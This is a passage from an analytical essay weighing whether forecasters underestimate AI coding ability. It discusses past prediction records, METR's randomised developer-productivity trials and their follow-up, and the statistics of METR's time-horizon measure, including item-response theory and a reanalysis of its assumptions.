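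Finally, people treat a present failure as a permanent one. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He suspected that language models might be the wrong tool, because they did not seem good at producing new insights near the frontier of knowledge. By August 2026 AI agents held five of the top ten places in a major forecasting tournament. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) still thinks his claim was probably true when he made it, but he has dropped his explanation for it. He has been working with an AI forecasting company, so he isn't neutral, but the tournament results don't depend on his opinion.

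De Neufville's observation was accurate, but he explained it wrongly. Engineers who report that an agent made a mess of their code may be just as accurate. They are making a forecast only when they add a reason why later models will fail too, and that reason needs testing.

### The forecasts that were too high

Programmers have heard for 70 years that their work is about to become unnecessary. In 1954 IBM's FORTRAN team predicted that the language would virtually eliminate coding and debugging. COBOL's designers chose English-like statements partly so that managers could read programs, and SQL's designers hoped that people with no programming training would query databases themselves. All three languages succeeded, and the number of programmers kept growing. The tools largely worked as predicted, but the forecasters were wrong about who would use them.

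AI researchers have also overestimated progress. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes a 1958 forecast by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Both forecasts of capability were far too high. The habit of underestimating AI is therefore recent, and almost all the evidence for it comes from the period since 2022.

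In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of the five bold predictions it has settled as missed, including these two. The website collects the most attention-grabbing predictions it can find, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

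Amodei predicted how people across the industry would use AI, which depends on habits and company rules as well as on AI's ability. Wolff's team at Anthropic did reach 90%, but a team that builds a coding agent is not typical. Hinton conflated what AI could do with how many radiologists hospitals would need. A system can read scans well without replacing a radiologist, who also examines patients, advises other doctors and is responsible for the diagnosis.

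The direction of the error depends a good deal on what people were forecasting:

| Forecast | Subject | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: chess champion by 1968 | Capability | 1997 | Too high |
| AI researchers, 2024: famous maths problem solved around 2054 | Capability | Apparently 2026 | Far too low |
| Todd, 2025: 32% on FrontierMath by end of 2026 | Capability | 94% by September 2026 | Far too low |
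| Survey analysed by Epoch AI: 88% on SWE-bench Verified by end of 2025 | Capability | 80.9% | Slightly high |
| The same survey: $16 billion in AI revenue by end of 2025 | Use | $30.4 billion | Far too low |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code within six months | Use | Missed | Too high |
| Hinton, 2016: no need to train radiologists | Jobs | Hospitals still train them | Too high |

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated what AI can do, though bold forecasts of job loss have often been too high. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment by now, and they were right. Customers have paid far more for AI than even enthusiasts predicted, which complicates any claim that models are impressive in tests but little use in practice. Companies can spend this heavily on AI without employing fewer people.

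Someone who cites FrontierMath to predict that engineers will soon lose their jobs is using the record of capability forecasts to support a forecast of job losses, and forecasts of job losses have a much worse record.

### Does the record predict another underestimate?

The underestimation view concerns claims that models can't do particular tasks, but most of the evidence is about forecasts of scores. Forecasting 32% when the result is 94% is not the same as saying that AI will never solve such problems. People also remember famous claims about limits partly because they were wrong, just as websites collect failed promises. A fair count would need a list of supposed limits written before anyone knew the outcome. Cotra's five unlikely tasks come close to that, and as of August models still hadn't done four of them.

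A bias also stops being useful for prediction once forecasters correct it. Todd says that he had fixed his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved. Other people adjusted more slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

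So some bias remained that spring, but that doesn't mean people should add extra to the current trend to correct for underestimation. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends, and Cotra's March guess suggests that a correction can easily overshoot.

Extending the trend in benchmark scores can also mislead people about ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted a general index of benchmark scores into a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models in September. He puts the comparable figure for research work inside OpenAI at about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. The 26.7 hours is an estimate, and some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, so the true gap could be much smaller. But even if the gap were only tenfold, people could underestimate next year's scores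 while overestimating how useful next year's models will be.

The underestimates are concentrated in checkable tasks such as maths and coding. METR's November tests included some judgement tasks, and models did worse on those. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasters would probably have kept underestimating progress in maths whether or not models were about to improve at judgement tasks, so their record is weak evidence of when that improvement will come. Success on boilerplate is weak evidence about hard engineering for the same reason.

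Forecasting is the best counterexample to the view that models will stay weak at every kind of judgement. Predicting political events takes judgement, and people underestimated AI there too. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, as de Neufville reports. However, forecasting questions come in large numbers and eventually get clear answers, so developers can measure whether a system is improving. A bank that replaces its payments platform sees only one outcome and never learns what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

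## Which evidence could tell a real limit from an underestimate

Suppose a bank's engineers say that agents write their data-access code well but handle the switch-over badly. Models may lack something the switch-over requires, or the engineers may have used an old model or given it too little information. An observation helps decide between these explanations only if it is much more likely under one than the other. Much of the evidence people cite in this dispute is about equally likely under both.

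### What both views expect

If models could do only routine work, engineers would say they use AI for boilerplate. They would say the same if models could do much more but nobody had yet given them harder work.

Records of use have the same weakness. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) most often involve documentation, testing and managing the outside code a project depends on. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) cites a study of more than 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of text models read and write, in which short, simple requests were very common and complex agent tasks were growing in number. Simple requests would be common whatever models could do, because a two-day project can begin with a single request, just as a two-second question can.

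The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of who made the decisions. In February 2026 Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to METR (2026), while Wolff's team at Anthropic had reached 90%. A low share could reflect slow adoption, and even a 100% share could fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since they already assume AI will do the executing.

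Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made which decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. People might do the planning because Claude plans badly, or because they already had a plan when they started. Sessions succeeded more often when the person knew the subject well, which fits the residue view. But on coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded at nearly the same rate as software engineers, which fits the opposing view.

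High scores on easy benchmarks are no better as evidence, since both sides agree models do well on easy tasks. Even a hard test stops being useful once models pass nearly all of it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the expanded set of time-horizon tasks as nearly saturated only weeks after METR introduced it.

### People delegate what they already trust

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and interviewed 53 people, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. Anthropic reports that the engineers tended to give Claude work that was easy to check, low-stakes or boring. One said that the more excited they were about a task, the less likely they were to use Claude. Most employees thought they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Whether a task is boring or low-stakes has little to do with whether Claude can do it.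 *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) reviews wider research on delegation and finds that trust consistently predicts what people delegate, along with difficulty, motivation and perceived risk.

Suppose an engineer's job includes 100 kinds of task. A model can do 60 of them, but she trusts it with only 30, so her usage log shows 30 at most. If a new model can do 80 and she still trusts it with only the same 30, the log doesn't change. The log can also appear to show progress when the model hasn't improved, because she has started trusting it with more tasks.

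Something like the latter seems to have happened with Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that Claude Code's longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that existing models could work alone for longer than people let them. According to the passage that Ftrain quotes from Anthropic's report, these minutes measure how long the model runs, so they are not comparable with METR's time horizons.

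What people delegate can also change quickly. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* reports that new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9% of the work Anthropic's staff did with Claude Code between February and August 2025, so the February figure was not a lasting limit. But models also improved during those months, so the figures can't show how much of the change came from trust.

Selection also raises the measured success rate. If the engineer hands over only the 30 kinds of task that the model does well, her log will show a higher success rate than if she handed over all 100. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which project maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, but that figure covers only changes somebody chose to make with an agent. Records of use therefore understate the range of tasks models can do, and probably overstate how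 well models would do on the tasks people don't give them.

### Tests on which the views differ

Researchers can avoid this selection by choosing the tasks themselves. In the table below, "the residue view" refers only to the capability version, because the organisational version would fit any result.

| Test | Residue view predicts | Underestimation view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a list of "expert only" tasks in advance and run successive models on it | Most of the list remains unsolved through several generations of models | Models solve most of the list within a few generations |
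| Hold human time constant and vary novelty or vagueness | Success drops sharply on novel or vague tasks, and newer models do not close the gap | Any drop is small, or shrinks with each new model |
| Improve elicitation on tasks that models have failed | Most failures persist | Many failures disappear |
| Compare the failures of different models | All models fail at the same kind of task, and go on failing | Failures are scattered, or a shared one soon disappears |

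People who believe in the limit should write the list of expert-only tasks, because otherwise they can say afterwards that the tasks were never the hard ones. A list for payments engineering might include designing a switch-over and finding the cause of corruption under load. Human experts would have to complete each task to show that it is possible, and the organisers would have to keep the list private so that developers couldn't train models on it. The organisers should also keep the list the same throughout the test, even if they see ways to improve it. When METR (2026) replaced its time-horizon tasks in January, it accepted that the new set measured a slightly different quantity.

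Researchers could test the effect of vagueness alone by writing several versions of a four-hour job, such as adding partial refunds to a payments service. One version would have a full specification. In another, the finance department would only complain that refunds are a mess, and the agent would have to find out what the department wanted. Finding that out takes time, so the vague version would need less code to keep the job at about four hours, and the researchers would time several engineers on both versions to check that the lengths matched. If models scored lower on the vague version and the gap stayed the same over several generations, that would be good evidence of a lasting limit, though a lower score by itself would not establish one.

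Existing results only hint at such a gap. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. The verifiable tasks also differ from the rest of that research in length, in novelty and in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

If success keeps rising as researchers improve elicitation, for instance by spending more on each attempt, the earlier failures did not reflect a real limit. The difficulty is helping the agent without doing the hard part for it. In Mastykarz's example of the new button, researchers could fairly let the agent search the company's documents, but telling it which service should own the new function would give away one of the answers.

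Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the group's standard for an employee. If each model had an even chance of meeting it and the results were independent, all six would fail one time in 64 (1/2⁶), so a shared cause is likely. The cause could be an ability that today's models all lack, background knowledge that only the staff have, or a demanding standard. Researchers would have to improve the elicitation and rerun the tasks to find out which.

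### A worked example with invented numbers

Let *L* be the hypothesis that models face a real limit on some kind of engineering task, and *U* the hypothesis that people are underestimating them. Suppose an observer gives each a 50% chance, then updates the odds of *L* against *U* by Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example of data-access code. All the probabilities here are invented.

She first hears that engineers use AI mainly for boilerplate. She gives this a probability of 0.8 if *L* is true and 0.7 if *U* is true. The odds of *L* therefore rise by a factor of 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and its probability goes from 50% to 53%.

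Suppose she instead learns that a new model has completed half of a sealed list of expert-only tasks. She had given this a probability of 0.6 under *U* and 0.05 under *L*, so the odds of *U* rise by a factor of 12, and its probability goes from 50% to 92%. Even someone who began 90% sure of *L* would now be only 43% sure. The report about boilerplate would have raised that person's confidence in *L* from 90% to 91%.

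About 19 independent reports about boilerplate would provide as much evidence as the one result from the list. In practice, 19 reports would provide less, because engineers use the same few models and read the same advice, so their reports are not independent.

Failure on this test is also weaker evidence than success. If the new model does not complete half the list, which has a probability of 0.95 under *L* and 0.4 under *U*, the probability of the limit rises only from 50% to 70%. One model's failure therefore leaves plenty of doubt, which is why the table requires several generations. People on the two sides would probably disagree about the 0.05, but they can write down their own figures before the test and see whose predictions do better.

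### METR's trial of experienced developers

The best-known experiment in this dispute was a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. On average the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

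Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

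The researchers measured the change in time as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

and found that *S* was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. They actually needed 119, and afterwards they believed they had needed about 80. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast 61 and 62 minutes. The raw averages showed an even larger slowdown of 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers corrected for this using the developers' own forecasts.

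Later papers used the trial in ways that fit the residue view. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* suggests high task complexity as a possible reason for the disappointing result, along with unreliable tools and too much optimism. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the trial with an earlier one of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which developers finished 56% faster. In that earlier trial, described in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), everyone had the same small job of writing a basic web server. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a further trial with 4,867 developers, in which the average gain was 26% but senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. Together, these results suggest that AI speeds up beginners on simple work and hinders experts on hard work.

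However, the trials differed in much more than difficulty. The web server was a new, self-contained program, much like many examples in the models' training data, and the people who wrote it had less experience. METR's tasks were not especially hard. The researchers had asked for tasks of no more than two hours, and one developer said his came "from the small end" of his usual work. The models mainly lacked unwritten knowledge, such as the fact that one odd line had to stay for old data to keep working.

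A slowdown also depends on how fast the person is without help. A maintainer who has made 1,500 changes to a project may finish a task before an agent finds the right file. AI slowed the developers more on the kinds of task they knew best, and they found it most helpful with unfamiliar ones. One thought his first attempt at using Git hooks (small scripts that run when a developer saves or shares changes) would have taken three hours longer without AI. So the trial measured how useful AI was to people who were already very good at the task, not how hard a task the AI could do.

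Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing too far from the slowdown, because later models might speed up the same developers on the same projects, and better elicitation might already do so. They also had early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change without help, although the agents left out things such as documentation and important tests.

The trial counts against a broad version of the underestimation view, because almost everyone involved expected too much of AI. Their forecasts, like Amodei's about code, were about the results of using AI at work, where overestimates are more common. But the trial is weak evidence of a lasting limit, since people on both sides could have expected the models of early 2025 to be of little use to such experts. A repeat with newer models would be more informative.

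### The follow-up

METR began that repeat in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the new data gave an unreliable signal, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI.

The new trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned about posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

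The developers' choice of tasks also distorted the result. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves eight hours on three of them and nothing on the other seven. AI would then save 24 hours out of 100, but if the developer withheld those three tasks, the trial would measure no saving.

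Statistical adjustment can't easily correct this problem. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* describes how METR adjusts for how long developers expected each task to take without AI. This makes the submitted tasks more comparable, but it can't supply data on tasks that nobody submitted.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more of the people who disliked working without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. METR thinks most of the distortion makes the speed-up look smaller than it is, and that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence"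 of how much more.

The developers' refusal to work without AI does not by itself show that it speeds them up, because the original participants believed AI was making them faster while it was slowing them down. Some of them said that using AI took less effort. People may be reluctant to give up a tool that makes their work more pleasant, even if it saves them no time.

The follow-up's results moved in the direction the underestimation view predicts, but they don't establish how large the change was. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor argument for a lasting limit, since it may well have disappeared within a year. Neither trial tested whether models could take over judgement tasks such as deciding whether to migrate.

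Surveys avoid the problem of refusals, but people's estimates of how much AI helps them are hard to trust. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. To illustrate the gap, METR (2026) describes a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven people answered ten or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

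A newer design avoids both refusals and withheld tasks by giving everyone the same task and letting everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They had eight working hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

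This was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two models, so it didn't measure how much either one helps compared with no AI. The running time of a script is also easy to measure. To study judgement tasks in the same way, METR could give everyone the same vague request and ask experienced engineers to grade the results without knowing which model each person had used.

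## Whether easy and hard tasks lie on one scale of difficulty

Testing models on hard tasks is expensive, because people have to write the tasks, time them and often grade the results. It would be much cheaper to test a model on easy tasks and calculate how well it would do on hard ones. This works only if easy and hard tasks lie on a single scale of difficulty and researchers know how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get harder.

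### How item-response theory works

Examiners have a similar problem with people. If one student scores 70% on an easy paper and another scores 50% on a harder one, the marks alone don't show who knows more. Item-response theory is a set of statistical methods that deals with this by giving every student an ability and every question a difficulty, both on the same scale. In the simplest version, called the Rasch model, the chance *p* of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two:

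ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

The left-hand side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A student whose ability equals the difficulty of the question has log-odds of zero, which means a 50% chance of success. One more point of ability raises the chance to 73%, two points to 88% and three to 95%. A computer can estimate the abilities and difficulties from the answers alone, by searching for the values that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most likely.

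Researchers can treat AI models as students taking a test and engineering tasks as the questions. Suppose a model passes 90% of data-access tasks and 50% of stored-procedure conversions. Its log-odds of passing the two kinds of task differ by 2.2, and if there is only one scale of difficulty, they must differ by 2.2 for every other model. A weaker model that passes 50% of the data-access tasks should therefore pass 10% of the conversions. If it instead passes 60% of the conversions, they are harder than data access for the first model but easier for the second, so a single scale can't describe both models.

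### METR's scale of human time

A Rasch difficulty of 3.2 means nothing to most people, and researchers can't assign one to a new task until several models have tried it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) instead measures difficulty by how long a task takes humans. This measure is the basis of METR's time horizons.

METR began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with the rules shown only through examples, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours. METR timed skilled professionals with about five years' experience, who made more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's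 human time is usually the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which reduces the influence of one very slow person.

Each model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits the line

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* · log₂(human time)

Here *a* reflects the model's overall ability, and *b* is how far the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. The 50% time horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*), the human time at which the log-odds reach zero. A task has to be one coherent piece of work, so METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

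### From half an hour to eight hours

Suppose a model passes 90% of 30-minute tasks, which is log-odds of about 2.2. Eight hours is four doublings away (1, 2, 4 and 8 hours), so the log-odds there are 2.2 − 4*b*. The prediction depends heavily on *b*:

| Fall per doubling (*b*) | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 8 hours | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 90% | 77% | 55% | 10.5 hours |
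| 0.6 | 94% | 90% | 73% | 45% | 6.3 hours |
| 1 | 96% | 90% | 55% | 14% | 2.3 hours |

A model that scores 90% on easy tasks could therefore complete most eight-hour tasks or fail six out of seven of them. Someone who has seen only that score can't tell which, even if difficulty lies on a single scale and the time humans take measures it perfectly.

The slopes for real models have been nearer the top of the table. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% time horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% ones, which implies a *b* of about 0.6. In METR's (2026) analysis of the method's assumptions, the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply about 0.4. At those slopes, a model that passed 90% of 30-minute tasks would pass between 45% and 64% of eight-hour tasks. Success on METR's tasks therefore falls quite gradually as they get longer, which gives some support to the underestimation view.

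METR also tried giving every model the same slope, and that version best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the calculation. If models share a slope, a score on easy tasks becomes more useful, because researchers can take the slope, *b*, from older models and estimate only *a* for the new one. But they know the slope only because they tested the older models on long tasks, and they would have to assume that the new model shares it.

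### How much an easy task reveals

Even when the slope is known, easy tasks are an inefficient way to measure ability. If a model's *a* rises by a small amount *d*, its chance *p* of passing a task rises by about *p*(1 − *p*)*d* on METR's curve. If *d* is 0.1, a 50% chance becomes 52.5%, but a 99% chance becomes only 99.1%.

A single pass or fail also varies by luck, with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Statisticians define the information in an observation as the square of its sensitivity to ability, divided by this variance:

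information = [*p*(1 − *p*)]² / [*p*(1 − *p*)] = *p*(1 − *p*)

That comes to 0.25 for a task the model passes half the time and 0.0099 for one it passes 99% of the time, or about one twenty-fifth as much. A hundred boilerplate tasks with a 99% success rate would therefore provide about as much information about ability as four tasks the model passes half the time. This quantifies the earlier point that correct data-access code hardly changes the odds that a model can design a switch-over. Tasks the model almost always fails also provide equally little information.

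Easy tasks are even worse for estimating the slope. In the table, success rates for slopes of 0.5 and 1 differ by only about two percentage points at 15 minutes, but by 22 points at two hours. If the 90% success rate at 30 minutes is exact, researchers would need more than 300 independent 15-minute tasks to separate the two slopes by two standard errors, but only about 20 two-hour tasks.

Scores on easy tasks can also distort the estimate for hard ones. METR changed all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Models occasionally fail tasks on which the fitted curve predicts almost certain success. Fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower, which raises the predictions for long tasks. Removing them made the curve steeper. Using other reasonable curves reduced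 recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35%.

### Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis

METR's line is based on the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. In October 2026, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by reanalysing the results of 26 AIs on METR's enlarged set of 228 tasks.

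Nguyen and Fithian first replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. The spline could bend anywhere but never reverse direction, and all the AIs had to share it. Their second model gave each task its own hidden difficulty. Human time predicted the average difficulty, but individual tasks and whole families of similar tasks could be harder or easier than their length suggested. They fitted both models to about four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Both models did better than METR's shared-slope line on all 12 measures of accuracy, although the advantage was too small to be certain for most individual AIs.

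The spline was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was barely harder for the AIs than a two-minute one. Elsewhere it was close to a straight line. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

This makes short tasks a poor basis for extrapolation. If a model passes 90% of both two-minute and 30-minute tasks, an observer might expect it to pass 90% of eight-hour tasks too, but the true figure would be 45% if the log-odds of success fell by 0.6 with each doubling of length beyond 30 minutes. Much boilerplate probably falls within the flat stretch, so progress from small pieces of boilerplate to larger ones may be weak evidence about longer work. The flat stretch matters less for measuring today's best models. METR's line fitted worst for AIs of the GPT-4 era,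 and for the strongest AIs all the curves nearly coincided.

Other flat or steep stretches could lie beyond 30 hours, where METR's tasks end. Uber's ledger migration took two years. One person working that long would put in about 4,000 hours, which is seven doublings beyond 30. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) found a similar problem with predictions over time. Four statistical models fitted METR's data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

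Tasks with the same human time also varied considerably in how hard they were for AIs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a time horizon of a little over two hours, always passed about a third of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the AIs. 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

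A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length mostly means that a model can do some of them and can't do others. Running the same task again adds little information. A bank that sees a model pass nine of its ten half-hour tasks should look closely at the tenth, because the model may fail it every time and may also fail longer tasks of the same kind.

Despite this variation, human time predicted difficulty well across METR's tasks as a whole. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each AI's ability without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, the results almost exactly matched METR's time horizons. This suggests that METR's figures track a general ability at this kind of software task, even where human time is a misleading measure of difficulty. But Nguyen and Fithian assumed, without testing, that the tasks represent real work and that one number for each task's difficulty and one for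 each AI's ability are enough.

### Tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could do well at things adults find difficult, such as playing draughts, while lacking the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Language models are uneven in a similar way. A model can succeed at one task and fail at another that seems no harder to a person, a pattern now called the jagged frontier.

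METR (2026) accepts that AI capabilities are uneven across kinds of task. In its list of the method's limitations, it reports that time horizons for maths are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models' vision is poor. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about two minutes for making coffee in the real world and about two hours for software.

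A fixed difference in difficulty between two fields need not prevent inference from one to the other. If visual tasks were always as hard as software tasks 64 times as long, researchers could adjust for six doublings and use the same trend line. METR found similar exponential growth in several fields, which gives this idea some support. This adjustment fails where human time doesn't predict AI success. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance software jobs and a model's success on them, although price should be a fair guide to the hours involved, and METR says it still doesn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian cite research that found human time a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

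Only some software engineering tasks lie on one scale of difficulty. Writing data-access code and converting a stored procedure may well do so. It is much less clear that deciding whether to migrate belongs on the same scale. Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 results give some reason for doubt, because models did worse on judgement tasks.

### Clean tasks and messy work

Most of METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result, and METR calls them much "cleaner" than real work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau.

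If that pattern holds for real work, messiness only delays AI progress, and engineers would not be left with the messy tasks for long. But even the messier tasks were scored automatically. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on the automatic score.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest a larger gap. Naam estimates that 80% time horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. At a ratio of 33, a half-hour task at OpenAI would be about as hard as a 16-hour benchmark task. He also argues that the gap is growing. If so, no fixed factor could convert benchmark horizons to real ones, and benchmark progress would become a worse guide to progress on real work.

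Part of the gap may come from whose time the researchers count. METR's human times are for people new to the project, such as freelancers. On some of METR's own coding tasks, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A bug that takes a maintainer half an hour could therefore take a contractor two and a half to nine hours. Once METR used the contractors' times, the models' results on these tasks were compatible with their time horizons.

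The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that take humans two to four hours. If those humans are OpenAI's own researchers, a newcomer might need days for the same tasks. If newcomers took five to 18 times as long, that would account for much of Naam's ratio of 33, though probably not all of it.

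Training may account for some of the rest. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) argues that AI companies deliberately train models on cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks like METR's, so the results are unlikely to generalise. METR largely concedes the problem. Companies can use any automatically scored task for reinforcement learning, so to avoid overestimating real performance, METR would need tasks more realistic than those the companies train on, which it says are hard to build.

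### How reliable the human times are

METR has few direct measurements at the hard end of its scale. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that the times for the other 26 were estimates. METR found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true time, and that 80% of individual timed attempts were within a factor of three.

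Errors of this size affect the longest tasks most. A task can rank among the longest because it takes a very long time or because somebody overestimated its length, so the longest recorded times tend to be too high. METR's rough correction would reduce Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR is very unsure of the size of this effect.

There are so few long tasks that a handful can also change the result a great deal. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to a little over seven, mostly because those tasks included a few machine-learning ones on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. When METR enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%.

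METR replies that its main result was always the rate of growth. Its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in individual times barely affect its estimate of how fast time horizons double. METR says it has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true time horizon, officially about five hours, is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

An independent check in November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supported this reply. It included the uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. This increase is roughly as large as METR's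 correction for noise, but in the opposite direction.

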